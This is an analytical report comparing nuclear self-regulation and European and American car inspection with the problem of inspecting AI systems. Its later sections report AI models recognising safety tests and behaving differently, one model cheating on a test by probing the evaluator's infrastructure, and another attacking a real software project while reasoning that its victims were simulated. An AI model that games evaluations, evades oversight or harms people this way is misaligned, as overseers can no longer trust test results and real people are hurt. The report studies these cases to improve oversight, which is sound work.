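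In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite explain why peer pressure and state power can work better together than either does alone. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator uses persuasion. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then prosecution, and finally takes away its licence. Starting gently avoids antagonising companies willing to comply, while the penalties higher up give the rest a reason to cooperate early. Under this scheme, a company may regulate itself only as long as self-regulation works. Pressure on Peach Bottom escalated in roughly this way, from private letters to a shutdown.

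Federal rules require nuclear utilities to train their staff properly, and the industry accredits the training programmes through INPO. According to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), five people decide whether to renew each accreditation, three of them from outside the nuclear utilities, and the NRC reviews the process every year.

The chemical and nuclear industries differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most, but evidence from elsewhere also suggests that outside pressure matters. In *Motivating without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash reviewed voluntary environmental programmes and concluded that the most effective ones depend on community pressure and the threat of regulation, though even their measurable effects were generally small. In finance, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own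 risks under a voluntary programme that began in 2004. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

The nuclear arrangement may be weakening. In March 2026 the NRC adopted changes that, together with others already made or proposed, cut its baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Nieh justified some of the cuts by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Most of these start-ups have yet to run a reactor, so they have not seen INPO's benefits for themselves. If they stay out and one of them has an accident, the older utilities could suffer for the mistakes of a company they never inspected.

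### How AI companies compare

AI companies meet the condition about the number of companies fairly well, as only six signed the White House accord of September 2026. But DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among them, and American companies cannot easily put pressure on those two.

AI companies' reputations are only partly shared. A catastrophe involving one company's model would probably bring regulation on all of them, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. But Amodei's "Race to the Top" works only if recruits can tell a careful company from a careless one, and a company competing this way may gain when a rival looks bad.

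Competition would also make peer inspection difficult. INPO's members agree not to use what they learn through INPO for commercial advantage. Such an agreement would be hard for AI companies, which are often only months apart, because an engineer who inspects a rival's laboratory might learn how to catch up. The Deepwater Horizon commission saw a similar obstacle when it considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, where companies feared exposing proprietary technology and breaking antitrust law. It still thought the idea was worth pursuing, with changes.

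AI companies look more like the chemical industry than nuclear power in how visible their conduct is, but there is less standardized data about them. King and Lenox could check members' emissions because the law required every large plant to report them in the same way. Wang and colleagues had no such figures for AI companies. In December 2026, six companies agreed to hire external auditors, who could fill part of this gap. However, INPO's grades put pressure on plant operators because rival executives hear them, and an auditor who reports only to the client would not create that pressure.

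Sanctions are the weakest point. Four AI companies weakened or dropped safety pledges without penalty, and AI has no mutual insurer that requires every developer to accept inspection. The White House might still make its accord binding, but the NRC already had the power to close Peach Bottom when INPO warned about the plant. Federal regulators cannot stop an American AI company by revoking its licence, because training or releasing a model requires no federal licence.

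## How cars are approved and inspected, and whether it works

In Europe, an outside body tests a car's design before the car can be sold, and inspectors examine each car every year or two after that. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own cars as safe, and the government acts afterwards if they are wrong. Decades of research have produced little good evidence that periodic inspection prevents crashes. There is better evidence that private inspectors are lenient with their customers.

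### From boilers to cars

Germany's TÜV companies are probably the best-known vehicle inspectors in the world. Much like INPO, they began with an accident and a voluntary scheme. In January 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. According to the German website Meile der Innovationen, the cause was a crack that an inspector could have found. Prussian officials had inspected boilers regularly since 1856, but Mannheim was in the more liberal state of Baden, which had no inspections.

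A year later, boiler owners in Baden founded a society to inspect and insure their boilers, following an English model. Membership was voluntary, and the society did so well that the authorities gave up state inspections, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*. Owners elsewhere formed similar associations. These later inspected lifts, power plants and, from the start of the 20th century, motor vehicles, according to TÜV Rheinland's company history. TÜV is short for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association.

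Brewers had good reason to pay for boiler inspections voluntarily, because a brewer whose boiler exploded lost the brewery. But much of the danger from worn brakes or a dirty exhaust falls on people other than the driver, and German law now requires drivers to have their cars inspected. The inspection system has such a good reputation that some people want a "TÜV for AI", although TÜV Rheinland also certified the French company that made the defective PIP breast implants.

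### One car through the European system

A company that wants to sell a new car model across the EU first needs type approval, an official decision that the design meets EU rules on brakes, lights, crash protection, emissions and dozens of other matters. The company applies to the approval authority of any one member state, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). The authority usually relies on a testing organisation it has designated, called a technical service, which is often a TÜV company. The technical service tests a few sample cars or watches the manufacturer's staff test them, sometimes in the manufacturer's own laboratory. Once one member state has approved the design, the others have to accept it.

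The approved sample may be better than the cars that leave the factory. Before granting approval, the authority therefore checks that the manufacturer has a reliable way of keeping production cars the same as the sample. It can return later to look at records and have cars tested. The manufacturer itself declares that each new car meets the rules, by issuing a certificate of conformity with it.

The hatchback has its first periodic inspection within four years of registration, and then at least one every two years. These are EU minimums, and some countries inspect more often, according to *Effekten af periodisk syn på ulykkesrisikoen* (Olesen, Øhlenschlæger et al., 2023), a Danish report on inspection and crash risk. The inspector tests the brakes and examines the tyres, steering, lights, bodywork and exhaust. If the car has a serious defect, the owner must repair it and bring it back.

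| Stage | Who checks | Who pays | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design approval | Technical service and approval authority | Manufacturer | National government and, since 2020, the European Commission |
| Production checks | Manufacturer, with visits from the authority or its agents | Manufacturer | Approval authority |
| Periodic inspection | Licensed private inspectors or a state agency | Owner | National or regional government |

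Countries differ in who may inspect cars. In Germany, TÜV inspectors do not do repairs, while Britain licenses ordinary garages, which can fail a car and then sell the owner the repair.

### American self-certification and crash-test ratings

The United States does not require government approval of a car's safety before it is sold. Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards, and each manufacturer decides how to make sure its cars meet them. The manufacturer then labels its cars as compliant and starts selling them. NHTSA buys some models and pays laboratories to test them. It also collects complaints from drivers, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall, in which the manufacturer has to fix the cars free of charge.

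This is first-party testing, but it isn't self-regulation, because the government writes the standards and can punish a company that breaks them. Manufacturers can launch a car without waiting for official approval, and the government needs fewer staff. But drivers may be the first to find a defect. Some General Motors engineers knew for years about an ignition switch that could slip, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. NHTSA staff twice considered a formal investigation and decided against it. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Type approval might well have missed the switch too, since approval tests check a few new cars against a list of known hazards.

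Road deaths can't show which system is better. The United States has more deaths per person than the EU, but Americans also drive much further.

Crash-test ratings work even though they carry no power to approve or recall a car. Euro NCAP, an organisation backed by European governments, motoring clubs and insurers, crashes new models and awards them up to five stars. In the United States, NHTSA publishes its own star ratings, and insurers fund a separate tester, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). These tests often go beyond the legal minimum, and a bad result can ruin a model's sales. Rover stopped making the Rover 100 soon after Euro NCAP gave it one star in 1997.

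Ratings also encourage manufacturers to design cars for the specific tests. In 2012 IIHS began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars. It later ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating. IIHS then added the passenger's side to its ratings, which it could do without a legislature's approval.

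### Does periodic inspection prevent crashes?

Inspectors find many defects, and defects cause some crashes, but this does not prove that inspections save lives. Finding a worn tyre prevents a crash only if the tyre would have caused one and the owner would not have replaced it in time. Some owners may even put off repairs until the inspection is due.

Defects also cause only a small share of crashes. Earlier estimates for developed countries ranged from 3% to 19%, according to Martín-delosReyes, Lardelli-Claret and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Periodic Vehicle Inspection on Road Crashes and Injuries*. In New Zealand, defects accounted for just 0.6% of injury crashes between 2015 and 2024, compared with 0.9% over the ten years before, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Cost benefit analysis of changes to vehicle inspection*. (New Zealand inspects its cars, so the share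 might be higher if it stopped.)

Norway ran the only randomised trial of car inspection. Fosser (1992) assigned 204,000 cars to annual inspection for three years, a single inspection in that time, or none. The inspected cars were in better condition, but the three groups had about the same accident rate. Martín-delosReyes and colleagues point out that Norwegian officials also stopped up to 20% of all vehicles each year for roadside checks. If those checks had already removed the most dangerous cars, the trial would have understated the effect of inspection in countries without such checks.

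Norway later introduced periodic inspection for everyone, and Christensen and Elvik (2007) compared accidents before and after inspection for about 253,000 cars. Cars with defects had slightly more accidents, and inspections got defects repaired. The accident rate should therefore have fallen after inspection, but if anything it rose slightly. The researchers suggested that people drive more carefully in a car they know is faulty and relax once it has passed. They also raised the possibility that owners who neglect their brakes tend to drive badly, in which case repairing the car would leave most of the risk in place.

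Olesen and colleagues studied far more crashes. They matched each of 72,089 Danish cars involved in crashes between 2009 and 2017 with five randomly chosen cars of the same age, weight and make. If inspections make cars safer and the benefit wears off, the crashed cars should on average have gone longer since their last inspection than the matched cars. They found no such pattern overall. Cars were about 3% more likely to crash three to six months after an inspection than just after one, but the difference was only marginally significant. They lacked registration numbers for about a third of the vehicles in crashes, which may have hidden part of an effect.

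Every car in the Danish study was inspected on schedule. The result is therefore good evidence against inspecting more often, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if Denmark ended inspections.

New Jersey stopped its safety inspections in August 2010. In *It's No Accident*, Hoagland and Woolley (2018) studied what happened next, using federal records of fatal crashes from 2000 to 2015. No neighbouring state was a good comparison. In Pennsylvania, for instance, deaths from car failure tended to fall when New Jersey's rose in the years before the repeal. They therefore built a "synthetic New Jersey", an average of states that had kept inspections, weighted to match New Jersey's record before the repeal. One version was 41% Massachusetts, 32% Virginia and 26% Rhode Island.

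New Jersey did not diverge from the synthetic New Jersey after 2010, either in total road deaths per person or in deaths involving car failure. It should have if the repeal had made cars more dangerous. As a check, the study repeated the comparison for 15 other states as if each had repealed its inspections, and New Jersey's gap was well within the range of theirs.

This study comes closest to answering legislators' question. But deaths from car failure are rare, so it could easily miss a small increase. It also relies on reports of what caused each crash, and police at the scene often can't tell whether a mechanical fault contributed. New Jersey also kept its emissions tests, so owners still had to take their cars to an inspection station.

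The main recent study in favour of inspections is *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities* (Acharya, AitBihiOuali and colleagues, 2023). It compared death rates across all 50 states from 1980 to 2015, adjusting for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes over time, and factors such as income. States with inspections had 5.5% fewer deaths per 100,000 registered vehicles (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 10.6%). Results from a second statistical method, meant to separate cause from correlation, also favoured inspections.

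The 5.5% figure is hard to reconcile with American research, cited by Olesen and colleagues, in which defects wholly or partly explained about 3% of fatal crashes. Inspections would have to prevent more deaths than defects appear to cause. Police may miss many defects. States that keep inspections may also differ in other ways that the adjustments did not capture. The true effect could also be near the bottom of the interval, where it would fit the other studies quite well.

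CITA, the international association of inspection organisations, partly funded that study, as CITA's *The benefits of safety inspection in the US* (2023) acknowledges. The funding doesn't make the result wrong, but an industry body is unlikely to publicise a study that finds no benefit from its members' work. CITA's *Relationship between vehicle defects checked in roadworthiness inspections and those identified in collision analyses* (2025) notes that the estimated benefit depends on the method. Studies that start from defects found in crashed cars generally predict smaller benefits than studies that compare groups of vehicles.

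Martín-delosReyes and colleagues reviewed 5,065 references and found only six studies that followed individual vehicles or drivers well enough to include. They concluded that inspection may be associated with slightly fewer crashes, but that nobody had shown it to be the cause. A reduction of 1% or 2% would fit most of this evidence. In a large country, that could still save many lives. But Danish owners alone pay about €85 million a year for inspections, and governments might save more lives by spending a similar sum on safer roads or on catching drunk drivers.

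### Repeals in America and a compromise in Europe

American states have been abandoning safety inspections for half a century. In 1973 NHTSA issued standards intended to make every state inspect cars, but it backed down in 1976 after the states objected. Of the 32 state programmes then running, 18 had ended by 2020 and no state had started a new one, according to Acharya and colleagues. Texas Public Radio's *Cars registered in Texas after 2025 will no longer need to pass* (2023) reported the law that ended safety inspections for most cars in Texas in 2025.

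New Hampshire passed a law in June 2025 to end vehicle inspections on January 31, 2026. Gordon-Darby, the company that ran the inspection programme, sued to keep it going, arguing that the state's plan for meeting federal clean-air law required the inspections. A judge ordered the state to continue inspections, but an appeals court suspended that order on April 30 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). In August, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed approving the change (Guillén, *EPA proposes letting New Hampshire end tailpipe inspections*, 2026). Final approval was still pending on October 1 (WZID, *Zeldin says Government is on schedule to approve permanently eliminating vehicle inspections*, 2026).

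Some New Jersey legislators want to bring back vehicle safety inspections through a bill sponsored by Senator Patrick Diegnan Jr., according to The Lakewood Scoop's *New Jersey Could Reinstate Vehicle Safety Inspections Under Proposed Law*.

The EU is keeping inspections but has declined to make them more frequent. In April 2025, the European Commission proposed yearly inspections for cars more than ten years old. Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament left this out of a provisional deal on December 2, 2026. Cars must still be inspected at least every two years, but inspectors will also check driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking, along with parts specific to electric and hybrid cars, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council,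 a nonprofit that campaigns for safer roads, complained in *EU drops annual checks for older cars in vehicle inspection deal* (2026) that the agreement does the bare minimum for safety. The Danish evidence supports dropping the proposal, since Olesen and colleagues looked separately at cars over ten years old and found no special benefit from inspecting them.

### Why garages pass cars that should fail

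Inspections achieve less if inspectors pass cars that should fail. Economists have studied this mostly through American emissions tests, which many states require and which produce millions of records. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* counts 40 state programmes, 27 of which relied on competing private firms and 11 on state-run stations.

A garage that both inspects and repairs cars can gain work by failing a car, but it can also lose the customer, who can go elsewhere for the repair and retest and may never come back. In *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, Hubbard (1998) found that California drivers could generally give private inspectors a reason to help their cars pass. In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2001) calculated that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a station where they had passed than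 to one where they had failed. Drivers also responded to a station's failure rate among all its customers, so a strict station could lose business from people it had never tested.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, asked whether competition makes this worse. They obtained the results of 28 million emissions tests from 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete by charging less, but they could compete by being quick or friendly, or by letting cars pass. The money at stake was mostly from future repairs. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost its owner over $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of such payments as gross margin.

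For each station, the researchers counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by somewhat under 0.1 percentage points, after they adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Because 93% of cars passed, that increase means roughly one in 100 of the cars that should have failed passed for each additional rival.

Bennett and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that stations in busy areas see cleaner cars or learn tricks from their neighbours. They looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police forces, universities and electricity companies. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby.

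The probable method of cheating was to erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, which makes the car report some of its self-checks as incomplete. New York let cars from 2000 or earlier pass with two incomplete checks, but newer cars with only one, so the older cars were easier to cheat with. Competition raised pass rates more for the older cars. New stations, which had few regular customers, were especially lenient where they faced competition.

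New York regulators carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of inspection stations in 2010 and revoked 66 licences. Leniency persisted, perhaps because auditors visit only occasionally while customers are there for every test. Stricter limits did not solve the problem either. Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, too soon for repairs to be a likely explanation.

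The problem is probably smaller for safety inspections than these findings suggest. A driver gains from a false pass on emissions because other people breathe most of the exhaust, but a driver with failing brakes has a strong personal reason to want an accurate result. A state can also change the incentive by running the stations itself, or by giving one company all the inspections in an area so that drivers can't go to a more lenient station. Either option would sacrifice some of the convenience and lower costs that led states to use private garages.

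### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Volkswagen cheated on the emissions test itself. It wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States that were fuel-efficient, powerful and within strict limits on nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, but it couldn't easily do all of this at once. When the cars' pollution controls worked properly, the magazine Consumer Reports found a "noticeable decline in fuel economy", according to *The Volkswagen Emissions Scandal and the Urge for Collective Punishment*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

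American law requires cars to be approved before sale for emissions, but not for safety. The manufacturer tests the car and submits the results, and the EPA issues a certificate. In the official test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds without needing to steer. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It turned the pollution controls fully on when these readings matched a test, and turned them down on the road.

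The certificate therefore accurately described how the car behaved in the laboratory. European regulators failed to detect the same kind of software because they too relied on a predictable laboratory test. EU law already banned such software, but approval authorities did not routinely examine a car's code or measure its emissions on the road. They had some warning, since the European Commission's own research centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Periodic inspection would not have helped much either, because tests such as New York's read the car's own diagnostic computer, which the manufacturer supplied.

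Researchers with no official role found the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions during ordinary driving. They tested three cars with portable equipment, and the two Volkswagens emitted many times the limit. The engineers reported this in May 2014 without knowing the cause.

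The EPA and California's air regulator then took up the case. Volkswagen blamed a software fault and offered a voluntary recall, but California retested repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. The university engineers had revealed the problem, but Volkswagen did not admit what it had done until September 2015, after the regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel models, which would have stopped their sale. AEI reports that the EPA's later tests found emissions up to 40 times the standard for the smaller engines and up to nine times for the larger ones. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

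The EU was already preparing a road test before the scandal, and applied it to new models from September 2017. Testers now drive the car in traffic with portable equipment, on a route that varies within set limits, which makes the test much harder for software to detect. Manufacturers won some leeway, so a car could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, reduced to 1.43 times for new models from 2020.

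A new type-approval law followed in September 2020. Each member state must now test a minimum number of cars already on the market, roughly one for every 40,000 new registrations, including cars that another country approved. The European Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. It also reviews national authorities' work, and the law sets stricter rules for technical services.

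The manufacturer still chooses which country approves its design and pays for the tests. An authority or technical service that is too strict can therefore lose business to a more lenient one, much as a garage in New York can. But since 2020, another country or the Commission has been able to buy the same model later and test it again, without depending on the manufacturer for fees.

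## How far car inspection is a model for AI

Some of the companies that inspect cars in Germany and Austria want to inspect AI as well. Their methods suit an AI system with one fixed job, such as reading traffic signs, but are much less suited to a general-purpose chatbot, because its maker keeps changing it and it can often detect when it is being tested.

### Proposals for a "TÜV for AI"

The Austrian inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA began developing a test for AI systems in 2020, with Johannes Kepler University in Linz and a software research centre in Hagenberg. In November 2023, as the EU was finishing its AI Act, the company proposed putting this kind of test at the core of the law's conformity assessments. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems* describes the test in three steps. The first is to define the system's intended use precisely enough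 for a tester to draw random cases from it. The second is to set minimum performance requirements according to the risk. In the third, the tester runs the system on an independent random sample and calculates whether it meets those requirements. The company rejects purely paper-based reviews of risky systems, and says its own audits of complex models have been affordable.

The German group TÜV NORD was more cautious about how much testers could yet do. In its *How do you test AI?* (2022), the security consultant Vasilios Danos said that many of the testing methods were still in the research phase. He described a project on AI for self-driving cars with the car-parts maker ZF and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The testers look for conditions that cause trouble, such as certain lighting or pedestrians in colourful hats, and probe further to find when the system fails. Small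 stickers placed by an attacker might also make it read a 30 km/h sign as 130.

Inspection companies already sell voluntary checks. TÜV SÜD has a test mark for low-risk AI, initially for software that controls automatic sliding doors and for vehicles that carry goods around warehouses. It also offers a certificate that a product meets some or all of the AI Act's general technical requirements, but says this does not replace the manufacturer's legal declaration. TÜV Saarland sells a seal for "tested AI applications". Its *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) lists what its inspectors check, starting with whether the product is an AI system at all and whether the law bans what it does.

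All these companies would earn money if the law required outside tests. The German trade association, TÜV-Verband, lobbies for them. Its *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, stresses the "important contribution" of independent third-party testing. TÜV AUSTRIA went further and recommended its own test catalogue as a basis for regulation.

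Their financial interest does not make their arguments wrong. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) examined 12 EU product laws and found that 11 had no requirements specific to AI. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of TÜV companies, used this finding to argue against exempting those products from the AI Act. Anyone can check the count by reading the laws, but a claim that TÜV tests would make AI safer is harder to check, and the studies of car inspection are a reason to ask for evidence.

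### A car and an AI system compared

EU rules require newer cars to have a braking efficiency of at least 58%, measured as braking force relative to the car's weight. An inspector can fail a car whose brakes fall below that number. Few AI risks have a pass mark like this. Danos pointed out that a test can give the probability of an error, but the authorities must then decide whether that probability is tolerable. TÜV AUSTRIA also left open how much uncertainty to allow in safety-critical systems. Even AI companies' own thresholds for the most severe risks are rarely numerical.

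AI tests are also less reliable than brake testers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, once misconfigured a test of hacking skills so that no model could solve it. AISI reports that the model it was testing tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model lacked skill.

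It makes sense to inspect cars every year or two because they wear out. Software doesn't, but the maker of an AI service can change it at any time, and some do so weekly. Cars are starting to have the same problem, because manufacturers now send them software updates over the internet. Under UN rules that the EU applies, the manufacturer must check whether an update affects anything in the type approval and, if so, go back to the approval authority.

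Inspectors test a whole car, in the condition its owner drives it. Testing an AI model by itself is more like testing an engine on a bench. The same model can do much more with a web browser, a program for running code and several hours to work than it can in a chat window. Safeguards added around a model can also make it safer. Danos suggested that if a camera system keeps misreading the road, the manufacturer can add radar and laser sensors as a backup. A test result therefore applies to one combination of model, tools and safeguards, and a company that builds a product on another company's model needs a separate test of that product.

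The biggest difference between cars and general-purpose AI is probably the range of uses. TÜV AUSTRIA's method depends on drawing random cases from the intended use. This is feasible for traffic signs, though even there Danos warned of an "incredible number of variables". Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people will ask a general-purpose chatbot next year. The requests that matter most, such as those from someone planning an attack, would be so rare that a random sample would almost certainly miss them.

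### An annual inspection of a medical chatbot

Suppose a hospital lets patients ask a chatbot about symptoms and medicines, and an inspector examines the chatbot once a year. This chatbot is easier to inspect than a general-purpose one because the hospital can supply a sample of real questions, with names removed. Some results would still go out of date quickly.

| What the inspector wants to know | How to find out | How long the answer lasts |
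|---|---|---|
| Does it recognise emergencies and give safe doses? | Doctors grade its answers to a random sample of questions | Until the next update |
| Does the advice change with wording or language? | Testers ask the same question in several ways | Until the next update |
| Does the maker test updates and follow up complaints? | The inspector reads records and interviews staff | Perhaps a year, if the procedures stay the same |
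| Does it know about new guidelines and withdrawn medicines? | The hospital checks it whenever medical advice changes | Needs continuous monitoring |
| Are patients coming to harm? | Doctors and patients report incidents, and staff review conversations | Needs continuous monitoring |

Sample size also limits what a yearly test can show. Suppose doctors grade 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find none dangerous. The inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, since the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of answers graded. If patients ask a million questions a year, that limit would still allow up to about 1,000 dangerous answers. To lower it to 100, doctors would have to grade 30,000 answers and again find none dangerous.

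If the maker changes the chatbot the following week, the inspector's figure describes a product that patients no longer use. A useful certificate would therefore name the exact version and the settings the hospital chose. The maker could rerun a standard set of questions after every update, while the inspector kept a second set secret because the maker might gradually fit the chatbot to the standard questions.

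### When a model recognises a test

Just as Volkswagen's software could tell an emissions test from ordinary driving, AI models can often tell a safety test from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It matters less in tests of knowledge, because recognising a test does not give a model the answers, although a model could deliberately do badly. It matters most in tests of how a model behaves when it has a chance to deceive someone or break a rule.

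In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could make this distinction. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the person had a real need or wanted to see how the AI would respond. Given one record from a test and one from real use, the weakest models would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. Of the closed models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did better than its older ones.

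These figures show what models can do when someone asks them directly. Li and colleagues did not measure how often models raise the question unprompted. Their records of real use came from public sources and may not match the conversations AI companies see.

In some tests, newer models themselves raise the possibility that they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

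A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may still behave as it would with a real user, so the 96% figure does not show an effect on behavior. Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring one. Its investigators looked inside Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits, and in 43% of the transcripts they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little about how the choices changed, or whether they changed for better or worse.

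Suspicion also seems to depend on the test. In an experiment on how models respond to hints about preferences, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models treated an interaction as an evaluation less than 5% of the time in every condition. The experiment counted only suspicions that appeared in the models' written reasoning, so the true rate could be higher. Still, a patient's question about cough medicine probably looks much more ordinary than an elaborate scenario in which an AI agent finds a chance to sabotage its employer.

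### Does recognising a test change the result?

The most direct way to find out whether a model behaves differently when tested is to tell it that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models' own values biased their answers, and found that a similar announcement greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models it was tried on.

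Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. A false description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one. This might explain some of the disagreement between the studies, since peralice's added line mentioned that the benchmark was about behaviour.

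Testers therefore cannot just assume that a model is on its best behaviour and mark it down by a fixed amount. In January 2026 Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic. According to a passage of Anthropic's report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think the results were much evidence. Testers may also disagree about what a result means. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test in July, newer models behaved better in reconstructions of the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagreed over whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

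### Where the likeness to Volkswagen ends

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat, but an AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. *AI Deception* (2023), an early survey that drew the comparison with Volkswagen, describes an experiment with simulated organisms in which researchers used a test to remove those that copied themselves too fast. The organisms evolved to hide their speed during the test. When this happens in an AI model, there may be no guilty engineer or incriminating line of code, and the company may not know about the problem. Heavy fines deter fraud, but here they could only encourage the company to look harder for such behavior.

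The cars' software also made them look cleaner than they were, whereas a model that suspects a test may behave worse. Mythos 5 did so in the July incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model thought the situation was simulated. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones could make the same mistake outside a test.

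Regulators dealt with Volkswagen's trick partly by testing cars on the road. AI companies can do something similar by studying records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. But outside testers would find this harder. The engineers who caught Volkswagen needed only a few cars and some portable equipment, while an outside tester of AI can't see other customers' conversations unless the company shares them, and sharing them raises privacy problems. Some tests also can't responsibly be run in the real world, such as giving a model access to a real power grid to find out whether it would attack it.

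Testers could also look inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. An independent tester could try this only with white-box access, so evaluation awareness strengthens the case for giving testers more access than customers have.

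### What carries over from cars

Inspection at fixed intervals is the feature least suited to AI, because an AI service may change many times between inspections. The EU's newer practice of testing cars already on the market is a better model. An AI tester could open ordinary customer accounts and test the service unannounced, including after major updates, so that the company could not prepare a special version for the test.

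Design approval could work for a system with a narrow purpose and an agreed pass mark, such as the traffic-sign reader. For a general-purpose model, approval could cover only a particular version with particular safeguards, and would need a rule like the UN's on car software to decide which updates require a new test. Even then, the approval would depend on tests that the model might have recognised as tests.

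Recalls should work better for online AI services than for cars. A car manufacturer has to get each car to a garage, but an AI company can withdraw a faulty model or restore the previous version for all its users within hours. That advantage disappears if the company has published the model's weights, because people can keep running their own copies. A regulator would need the legal power to order a recall and a way to hear about faults quickly.

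Crash-test ratings are the easiest part to copy, since a rating organisation can work without legislation and can replace a test that becomes too easy for newer models. It would need to keep some tests secret and change them often, or companies would improve only what it measured, much as carmakers first strengthened the driver's side, which crash tests measured. Ratings would probably help a hospital choose between medical chatbots, but they would do less to reduce the risk of AI helping people make weapons, because that risk falls mostly on people other than the customer.

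## Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat and the reform of financial auditing

A crash-test organisation funded by insurers can give a car one star without losing income. But an auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits may lose that client if it honestly reports bad news, and other companies may then avoid it too. Choosing an auditor because it is likely to be lenient is called auditor shopping. It is similar to a New York driver choosing an easygoing garage, though more money is involved.

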